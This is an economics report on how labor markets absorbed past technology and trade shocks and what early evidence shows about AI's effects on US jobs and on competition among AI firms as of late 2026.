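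Feigenbaum and Gross can't tell whether new firms provided these jobs, because the census recorded workers' occupations and industries but not the age of their employers. Most of the growth in a city's secretarial work came from industries that had not previously employed secretaries there, but the employers could still have been old firms, such as a decades-old medical practice that hired a stenographer to take notes on patients.

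The adjustment also depended on the state of the economy. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a changeover. Results were also worse in manufacturing cities, perhaps because factories mostly hired men. So a shock that removed only 2 percent of young women's jobs could reduce their employment if it came when few employers were expanding.

### Chinese imports

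China's manufactured exports grew rapidly in the 1990s and even faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American makers of textiles, furniture and electronics lost sales, and many closed factories. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing jobs to this competition.

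Those three economists had already found that the places most exposed to Chinese imports lost factory jobs without gaining enough others to replace them. In *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), they and two coauthors followed both places and workers up to 2019. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form one local labor market. To separate China's growth from changes in American demand, they predicted each industry's imports from how much more China was selling to eight other rich countries. The table shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average differed from an average one.

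| Difference since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −3 | +21 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |

By 2019, exposed places had gained jobs, yet a smaller share of their residents had one. Both can happen if the population grows. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age residents, of whom 700 work. If it gains 21 jobs and 45 residents, the share in work falls from 70 to 69 percent. (The fall by 2019 is too imprecise to rule out no change, though the fall by 2010 is clear.)

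The new jobs went mostly to new workers, many of whom had been under 18 in 2000, while others were immigrants starting their first American job. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, followed by retail and restaurants. College graduates accounted for over 95 percent of the net gain, and employment of people without degrees didn't begin to recover until about 2015. The jobs were also worse on average. Of the 21 extra jobs per 1,000 residents, about 13 paid in the bottom third of the 2000 earnings distribution, and only one paid in the top third.

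Few factory workers moved into the growing industries. Within each zone, a net of only 2 people per 1,000 residents moved from manufacturing into other work, compared with 35 additional jobs outside manufacturing. Workers in exposed zones also became less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what economists usually assume. Autor and colleagues suggest that family ties, a lack of money or cheap local housing may have kept people in place, or that the places they might have moved to were losing factories too. Displaced telephone operators, by contrast, were somewhat more likely to move away.

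By 2010, the employment rate of people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 had fallen by nearly 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but these workers were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have reached high-paying jobs and more likely to work in industries that pay everyone less. Workers who had started on low pay did worst.

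Two features of the calculation make these losses look small. It covers everyone who worked in manufacturing, including the many who were never laid off, so the average loss among displaced workers must have been much larger. It also drops people once they turn 65, so by 2019 it no longer included anyone who was over 45 in 2000, and older workers usually have the most trouble finding new jobs.

In an essay for the research organization Equitable Growth, Autor, Dorn and Hanson call this adaptation "generational". Most places took more than a decade to get back to as many jobs as before, and most of the new jobs went to people other than the displaced workers.

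### Jobs that moved inside firms

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) found a faster recovery, using confidential Census Bureau records of every private employer outside farming from 1997 to 2007. On average, Chinese competition lowered a local area's manufacturing employment by 0.55 percent a year and raised its service employment by 0.40 percent a year. The gains offset the losses because the service sector is more than three times as large. In a town with 1,000 factory jobs and 3,000 service jobs, that implies about 5 or 6 factory jobs lost and 12 service jobs gained each year. The effect on total employment is not clearly different from zero.

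The two teams disagree about when other jobs made up for the factory losses. *Places versus people* finds that other jobs had made up for about 60 percent of the losses by 2010. Bloom and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of earlier studies to three choices: which system to use to classify firms by industry, whether to measure imports relative to market size or the number of workers, and whether to start the analysis in 1997 or 2000. They consider none of these choices simply right or wrong, so how quickly places recovered remains uncertain.

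About 40 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs dropped out of the manufacturing figures because their plants stayed open but changed their main activity. For example, a plant that made electrical goods might start to design and sell them while a supplier in China made them. About 80 percent of the loss was at firms that were adding service jobs at the same time, though not necessarily in the same town. Firm closures, after allowing for new manufacturers, accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, compared with about two-thirds in US manufacturing as a whole over those years.

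Established employers also created most of the service jobs. About three-quarters of the gains came from firms with more than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter came from new firms, after subtracting closures. These shares are among the best available evidence on whether startups replace jobs after a large shock, and they suggest that startups create some of the replacement jobs but not most of them. New firms still mattered more than usual, since existing firms accounted for all of the ordinary growth in service jobs over the same decade. A shortage of startups might therefore have slowed the recovery a little, unless large firms had expanded further to compensate.

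A firm that reallocates jobs internally doesn't necessarily keep its workers. If a manufacturer closes a plant in Ohio and hires designers in California, economists who study the firm see a reorganization, even though the Ohio machinists were laid off. Bloom and colleagues couldn't follow individual workers, but Autor and colleagues could, and they conclude that such firms moved relatively few of their factory workers into the new jobs. Few workers moved from manufacturing to services, even with the data counting a plant's staff as having moved when the plant changed its activity.

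Whether a place gained jobs depended heavily on education. Bloom and colleagues split local areas by the share of residents with a college degree in 1990. For a given rise in imports, the more educated areas, including much of the West Coast and most big cities, lost manufacturing jobs faster, but their gains in service jobs clearly outweighed the losses. In less educated areas that relied heavily on factories, many of them in the Midwest and the South, service gains barely made up for the losses. Almost all of the plants that switched from making goods to providing services were in the more educated areas. Bloom and colleagues did not compare areas by startup rate, which would have tested the dynamism hypothesis more directly.

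### German robots and retraining

German manufacturers installed large numbers of industrial robots from the 1990s onwards. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) uses administrative records for 1994 to 2014 to compare places whose industries used many robots with places whose industries used few. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but gains in business services left total local employment unchanged.

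Robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many of these workers switched occupations while staying with the same employer. A revised version of the study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), found that employment became more stable for workers already at these firms because they took over new tasks in their original plants. Young people entering the labor force were hurt most, since manufacturers created fewer jobs for them. According to a summary in the University of Konstanz's *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik*, young people responded by choosing college and university over vocational training.

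It is less clear whether the workers who stayed gave up wages for this security. In an early draft, *German Robots*, the same economists found that greater job stability came with lower wages, mainly for medium-skilled machine operators. The 2021 version emphasizes that the new jobs were better than the old ones by several measures. Either way, these workers didn't have to look for a new employer, so the startup rate mattered little to them. It might have mattered more to school-leavers, but the results compare industries, so they can't show whether new or old firms provided the service jobs.

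A second German study covers new technology and reorganization more broadly. Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2024), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, found that firms making such changes needed fewer people for routine jobs relative to jobs that involve abstract tasks. However, their routine workers were no more likely to end up out of work than workers at unaffected firms, and their earnings grew as fast. The firms offered them retraining for more abstract jobs. Some moved up within the company, and others moved to better jobs elsewhere.

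Workers over 55 were the exception. Battisti and colleagues found that new technology lowered their earnings and made them more likely to leave the labor market for good, whatever tasks they had performed. Because these workers were close to retirement, they and their employers had less reason to invest in training. Older telephone operators also stopped working in larger numbers than their younger colleagues.

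Firms with apprenticeships or unions were more likely to retrain their staff. Both are less common in the United States, which limits how well the German results can predict what would happen there. A firm that can afford to reorganize and retrain is also probably doing well, and its success may lead to job losses at competitors that haven't modernized. A study that covers only the firms adopting a technology would miss those losses.

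Both German studies weaken the idea that absorbing workers depends on startups. A low startup rate might even coincide with better retraining, if large, established firms are the ones with the resources to train people. But a firm can't keep its staff by retraining them when demand for its products collapses, as it did for Nokia's phones.

### New kinds of work

New kinds of work helped replace the switchboard jobs, and economists have tried to measure how often such work appears. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a study by David Autor and three coauthors that counted new job titles in official dictionaries of occupations between 1940 and 2018. Many were specialized versions of older titles, such as "medical stenographer", which came from "stenographer". New work produces the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

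Feigenbaum and Gross checked other explanations for the recovery in young women's employment. If displaced operators had competed for a fixed number of jobs, wages in the growing occupations would have fallen. Feigenbaum and Gross found no detectable fall, but their wage data are too noisy to rule out changes of up to 10 percent either way. Cheaper telephone service can't have created the jobs, because phone companies usually raised their prices after a changeover. Dialing also saved little time, less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

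Secretarial work had begun to spread across industries before cities automated their telephone exchanges. The top five industries employed 63 percent of young women working as secretaries and typists in 1910 and 46 percent in 1940. But secretarial work grew faster in the cities that had automated their exchanges. Some employers there may have wanted secretaries for years and found them once the telephone company stopped hiring so many young women.

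New kinds of work offer little help to displaced workers. The women who benefited were mostly too young to have been telephone operators, and someone who had spent fifteen years at a switchboard might not have had the skills to take dictation. This history is therefore stronger evidence that the next generation can find work despite AI than that people who lose jobs to AI will do well.

### Would an AI shock be similar?

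In the earlier cases, many of the new jobs were in offices. People who would have become operators became secretaries instead, American manufacturers added designers and managers, and German factories trained routine workers for abstract tasks. AI can do a growing share of this work. If it displaces a customer service agent, retraining as an office administrator may protect the agent only briefly. The jobs that grew in places exposed to Chinese imports, such as nursing, teaching and restaurant work, depend more on being physically present. They are more likely to offer lasting work, but many pay less than the office jobs at risk.

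A weakness of this argument is that few people in 1920 could have named the offices that would hire their first stenographer ten years later. Jobs that AI helps to create may be just as hard to foresee. But they will employ people only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI does, and that was easier when the competing machine could only connect telephone calls.

AI also spreads differently from mechanical switching. The switches eliminated jobs abruptly in each city but took almost 60 years to reach the whole Bell network, covering 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. An operator could move to a city that still used switchboards, and the economy had decades to adjust. A new AI model becomes available to employers everywhere on the same day, though firms may take years to reorganize around it. Feigenbaum and Gross expected in early 2024 that most modern automation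 would arrive more gradually than the switches did in a single city, giving young people time to choose other careers. That looks less likely now because AI has improved so quickly since then, and a student may train for an occupation that shrinks before graduation.

The China shock suggests that even slower changes could take years to absorb. It accounted for only about a quarter of the loss in manufacturing jobs, yet affected places took between a few years and more than a decade to replace the jobs they lost. AI might do less lasting damage to particular towns, because office jobs are more widely spread than furniture factories. College graduates also tend to respond more to distant job openings than other workers do. But educated cities gained most after the China shock because they could add professional and managerial jobs, and those cities may be the most exposed to AI.

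AI could also harm different workers than earlier shocks did. Mechanical switching and Chinese imports hurt established telephone operators and American factory workers, while newcomers found jobs. In the German robot study, established workers kept their jobs and newcomers lost out. The Danish firms that adopted AI and then hired fewer people look more like the German case. If that pattern continues, people now leaving school would struggle, even though young people adjusted best to mechanical switching and Chinese imports.

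## How large is the AI labor shock so far?

By late 2026, AI had caused few job losses that show up in economy-wide US data. The clearest sign of a shock is weak hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of that weakness is due to AI.

### The labor market in November 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000, though forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The agency also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Health care, manufacturing and construction added jobs, while hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

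Unemployment can stay low with almost no job growth if few people are joining the labor force. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said that job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero over the previous year.

A more worrying possibility is that people have given up looking for work, which would hide a shock, but the labor force grew by 337,000 in the year to November when measured consistently. The published figure fell by 1 million, mostly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising earlier months, as the labor economist Guy Berger explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work held steady at 80.7 percent.

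Two other figures seem to show slower absorption. The median unemployed person had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the highest median in five years, and 28 percent had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger considers these figures misleading, because the number of people unemployed for 14 weeks or less has fallen while the number unemployed for longer has not changed. For example, if 40 people have been searching for a long time and the number searching briefly falls from 60 to 50, the share of long searches rises from 40 to 44 percent.

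That is good news about unemployment, but less clearly good news about absorption. If fewer people become unemployed, the number unemployed for 15 weeks or more should also fall after a few months. It hasn't, which is consistent with a small group finding it harder to get back into work.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026 (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026), so the monthly average attributed to AI is around 0.3 percent of that total.

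The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because it includes some layoffs that had other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that some companies may be cutting jobs to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse excessive hiring during the pandemic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 planned job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the drop must partly reflect how companies choose to explain their decisions.

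Goldman modeled a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June. But the bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centers has grown by 319,000 more than the industry's normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers or customer service agents could move into them easily.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review by Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists, describes AI's labor market effects as "small and somewhat mixed". The economists, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still ahead.

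One reason for the small effect is that many businesses barely use AI. About 25 percent of US establishments used it in the latest Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The productivity gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, which would also help explain why there have been few layoffs.

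According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of a shock comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll company ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could do.

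Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. Employment in the group most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. The three economists therefore see no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the other. This 19 percent gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and it has not affected base pay.

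The 19 percent gap compares employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, so it does not measure the share of these young people who are out of work. Someone who takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead of a more exposed one widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed group. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. The published figures imply that for every 100 young workers in November 2022, the more exposed occupations had lost about 6 by June 2026 and the less exposed ones had gained about 4.

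Some of the young people who would once have become programmers or customer service agents may therefore have found other work, as young women did after telephone exchanges became automatic. The data can't confirm this, because they don't follow rejected applicants. Young workers did worse than the net loss of 2 suggests, since employment grew in every older age group.

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn more slowly away from colleagues.

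Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for remote work or exclude technology firms. Employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to complement their own work. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

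But they also list several reasons for doubt:

- The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates most.
- Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.
- The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.
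- Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point the same way but have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Earlier versions of the study made such an estimate its headline result.

The main analysis includes only firms present throughout the period, and few of them have fewer than 10 employees. If startups founded after 2021 hired the graduates whom older firms turned away, the headline figure would not show it. The economists get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

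### Do firms that adopt AI employ fewer people?

Another approach is to follow individual firms before and after they start using AI. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports a study of more than 21,000 US firms using spending records from Ramp, an expense-management software company, and workforce data from Revelio Labs. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over the next two years.

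All of this growth came from the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, initially about $30 a month. Lighter users saw no clear change. Entry-level headcount at the heavy users grew 12 percent, which seems to contradict the ADP evidence.

This result calls for caution, partly because Ramp has a commercial interest in showing that business spending on AI pays off. More importantly, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and Kharazian notes that adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital. A company that has just raised $20 million might buy AI tools and hire ten engineers in the same month, without either decision causing the other. Even if AI caused the growth, adopters may have won customers from firms that then hired less, in which case total employment would rise by less than 10 percent, or not at all.

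Bonin and colleagues found the opposite among Danish firms, which hired less after adopting AI. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, which may use AI to build more products while other firms use it to save labor. Neither result establishes how AI affects a whole economy.

Other studies find little or no effect on jobs. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employment records. It found that AI had changed their tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. A Federal Reserve note found no evidence that adopting AI reduced firms' job postings. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, and gains were as common as losses.

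The two Danish findings may be compatible, because records of people who use AI at work show little about what happened to people whom firms never hired.

Job advertisements are also becoming harder to interpret. Irwin reports that openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Both sectors employ many people whose work AI could do. But the overall hires rate did not change. One explanation is that openings take time to fill. Another is that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, as research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

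### Why slower hiring is a different test

After a mass layoff, experienced workers need to find employers who value what they know. Graduates who never got a first job haven't lost a good match with an employer, and losing one was the main cause of lower hourly wages among displaced workers in Washington State. But these graduates also have no severance pay and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. They need other employers willing to hire beginners, as young US firms often are, so a shortage of such firms might hurt them more than it hurts displaced workers.

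Slower hiring harms displaced workers too. If employers use AI instead of replacing people who leave, no one loses a job, but fewer jobs open up.

A firm can shrink quickly by not replacing people who quit. The quits rate was 2.1 percent a month in October 2026, so a firm that lost workers at that rate and replaced none would be a fifth smaller in less than a year. At the 3 percent rate of 2021 and 2022, it would take about seven months. When fewer people quit, firms that want to cut staff have to wait longer or dismiss people. Declining dynamism could therefore mean that more of an AI shock comes through layoffs and less through slower hiring, although nobody seems to have tested this.

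### Which exposed workers could adapt?

High exposure to AI matters less for people who could easily change jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that employ 95.9 percent of the US workforce. The index combines workers' savings, their age, how dense their local labor market is, and how well their skills transfer to other work, according to a companion Brookings article, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

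Workers who are more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have little capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them are women.

This suggests that a shock to office work might do less damage than an equally large shock to factory towns. But the index describes the average worker in an occupation, and Hanushek and colleagues found that such characteristics poorly predict an individual's losses. The index also doesn't measure whether jobs will be available. An accountant's skills may transfer well to financial analysis, but that helps little if AI reduces hiring in both occupations at once.

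Some early evidence comes from Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who found that people who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

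These are the most direct estimates of absorption after AI-related job loss, but they include people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs for other reasons. A general slump in technology or marketing would produce the same pattern. Mei could follow people for a full year only if they lost their jobs early in the period, so the 10-point figure rests on fewer cases.

Absorption has worsened in one respect for displaced workers in general, because a smaller share of those who find new jobs match their old pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 through 2025, up from 6.3 million in its previous survey, which covered 2021 through 2023. Nearly two-thirds of those who had held their jobs for at least three years were working again in January 2026. Among those who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49 percent earned at least as much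 as before, compared with 62 percent in the previous survey.

AI can't explain much of that decline. All the layoffs that companies blamed on AI up to October 2026 amount to less than 3 percent of the 7.4 million. The previous survey also covered an unusual hiring boom, when displaced workers could bargain for better pay. Still, the decline means that workers displaced by AI would enter a labor market that already offers worse terms than it did a few years ago.

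### How fast could the shock grow?

Forecasts range from slow change to an upheaval within a few years, and they measure different things.

| Forecaster | Predicted effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, with slower hiring reducing employment by a further 3% | About a decade |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation | By 2035 |
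| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | One to five years |

The first two forecasts are fairly close, since Goldman's 9 percent is about 15 million people, near the top of McKinsey's range. Both count people who have to leave their current work, and most of them might find other work, so neither is a forecast of unemployment. Goldman's figure was 6 or 7 percent in August 2025, and it depends on the assumption that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent.

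Amodei's forecast is much more drastic. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has since described people focusing on the tenth of a job that AI leaves them, which implies less job loss. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will not soon eliminate large numbers of office jobs. Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core tasks.

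The low layoff rate of 2026 is weak evidence for the slow view, because job losses from automation have often come during recessions. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027 and expects larger effects from AI in later years.

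The timing of job losses matters as much for absorption as the total. If AI displaced 15 million people evenly over ten years, it would displace 125,000 a month, which would raise current layoffs by about 8 percent. If half of them lost their jobs during a two-year slump, that would be about 310,000 a month, in addition to the layoffs that any recession brings. Retirements and job changes could make up for much of the loss if it were gradual, but in a slump other employers would have to expand when demand was weakest.

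## Do compute and data keep new firms out?

If AI displaces many workers, the number of firms able to hire them will depend partly on whether new firms can compete in an economy that uses AI. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of data and compute (computing power), and established companies hold most of both. How far this keeps new firms out depends on what a firm does with AI. Model builders, a small group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models. Product makers sell software built on those models, such as a tool that drafts contracts for law firms. Ordinary firms, from dental clinics to steel mills, only use AI, and they provide most jobs.

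Model builders employ few people relative to their revenue. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts yearly revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, $1 billion of sales supports about 70 jobs. Barriers to model building therefore directly remove few job openings for displaced workers. They could remove many more if a few model builders could dictate terms to everyone else.

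### The cost of building a leading model

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a model into three parts: a large fixed cost to train it on vast amounts of text and other data, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to a particular use, such as answering customers' questions, and a small cost for each answer. A company with a billion users spreads the training cost over more people than one with a million, so it can charge less and still make money. One model can also serve many markets because it can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays.

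How many model builders can survive depends on whether the fixed cost or the market grows faster. If the builders are equally good and share the market evenly, the number that can break even is

*n* = (*R* − *C*) / *F*

where *R* is the market's yearly revenue, *C* the cost of serving customers and *F* what each builder must spend to keep its model competitive. With revenue of $100 billion, serving costs of $40 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion, six builders can break even. If the fixed cost triples while revenue and serving costs only double, there is room for four. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that rising costs were pushing the market towards monopoly, but that it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

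Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its spending on compute and infrastructure. The company spent nearly $10 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), while Epoch AI cites a company projection of $4.5 billion for all of 2025. Some of this revenue growth may have come at rivals' expense, so it doesn't prove that the market has room for more builders.

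A newcomer also has to pay for much more than one training run. Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. But most of the money goes on running experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of the models it released.

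Companies that follow the leaders may need less research compute, because they can copy what worked and skip many of the failed experiments. Two Chinese model builders, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over periods of about a year, each less than 5 percent of OpenAI's total for 2024. If they were saving on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

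The market for AI models has become more crowded since 2023. When Korinek and Vipra first described it that September, GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, 16 companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) measures the use of models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The largest provider has 19 percent of use, and the concentration index is about 0.115, compared with 0.25 for a market of four equal firms. The whole market is probably more concentrated, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who want to switch between models.

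### Scarce chips and cloud capacity

The companies that supply AI model builders are more concentrated than the builders themselves. Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for the graphics chips that AI data centers use, according to a February 2024 estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the cloud market, where firms rent computing power. Building independent capacity is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion before it opens.

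Compute is also scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies' record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, because usage was growing faster than the price of each unit was falling. In a shortage, suppliers have reason to favor customers who can commit to huge purchases years ahead, which startups can't do.

These pressures may ease. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Google's own chips are also a serious rival to Nvidia's, and the computing power of those shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. In another analysis, Epoch AI concludes that the leading model builders probably get less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a large share for other firms.

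### Data that improve with use

A company with more customers collects more data about them, which can improve its product and attract still more customers. Jan Eeckhout and Laura Veldkamp modeled this advantage, with data-rich firms investing to produce more at a lower cost. In a related model, Maryam Farboodi and coauthors found that data widen the gap between large and small firms, but that a small firm that uses data well can overtake a traditional incumbent if it can pay for its early growth.

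Whether data keep newcomers out depends on how quickly additional data become less useful. In simple forecasting problems, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If an incumbent has 1 million records and a newcomer has 10,000, the newcomer's error is ten times as large. If each collects 10,000 more, the newcomer's error falls by 29 percent and the incumbent's by half a percent. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that data can favor the firm that is behind when the value of additional data declines quickly enough, according to Korinek and Vipra. The newcomer still has to win its first customers with a worse product.

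The quality of AI models depends more on access to good text, images and video than on data from users. Google and Meta can train on what people post on their own platforms, but many other owners have restricted access to their material. A survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data collection software. Models can generate artificial training data to replace some of what is missing, but this takes compute, so a company short of data can do it only if it has enough money.

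Data may protect incumbents more among ordinary firms. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes training data, which give a system its general abilities, from input data, the specific information it needs for each prediction. A new clinic can rent a model with general medical knowledge just as a hospital group can, but it has no patient records to feed into the model, while the hospital group has decades of them.

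### Distribution, partnerships and hired-away teams

Large technology companies can add AI to products that people already have open all day. Microsoft and Google have built it into their office software and email, so a startup selling a better writing assistant has to persuade customers to pay for a second one. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that switching gets harder once a customer has adapted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products.

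Combining a model builder with a company that sells its models can benefit customers by removing one of the profit margins they pay for. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the combined seller pays no license fee, so it has more reason to adapt the builder's model to its customers' needs. But if it has to use that model, it can't switch to an entrant's model that would cost less to adapt. The result depends on which effect is larger.

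The largest cloud companies also invest in the model builders that rent their computers. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, along with some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The model builders had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for the model builders to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack.

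The sums have since grown much larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, reports from a draft of Anthropic's stock market filing that the company has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's. Press estimates of its total compute bill vary widely. Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, so it could gain from treating Anthropic badly. Buying from several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection that a startup with one cloud contract wouldn't have.

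Large companies have also absorbed possible rivals without buying them outright. In March 2024, Microsoft paid the startup Inflection AI $650 million for a license and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals that year with Adept and Character.ai. In 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hired its leaders.

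Such deals can remove a competitor without any firm closing, so the Census Bureau would record no exit. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of models helped drive the deals of 2024, which suggests some of these startups would have struggled anyway. The prospect of a payout may also encourage people to start firms.

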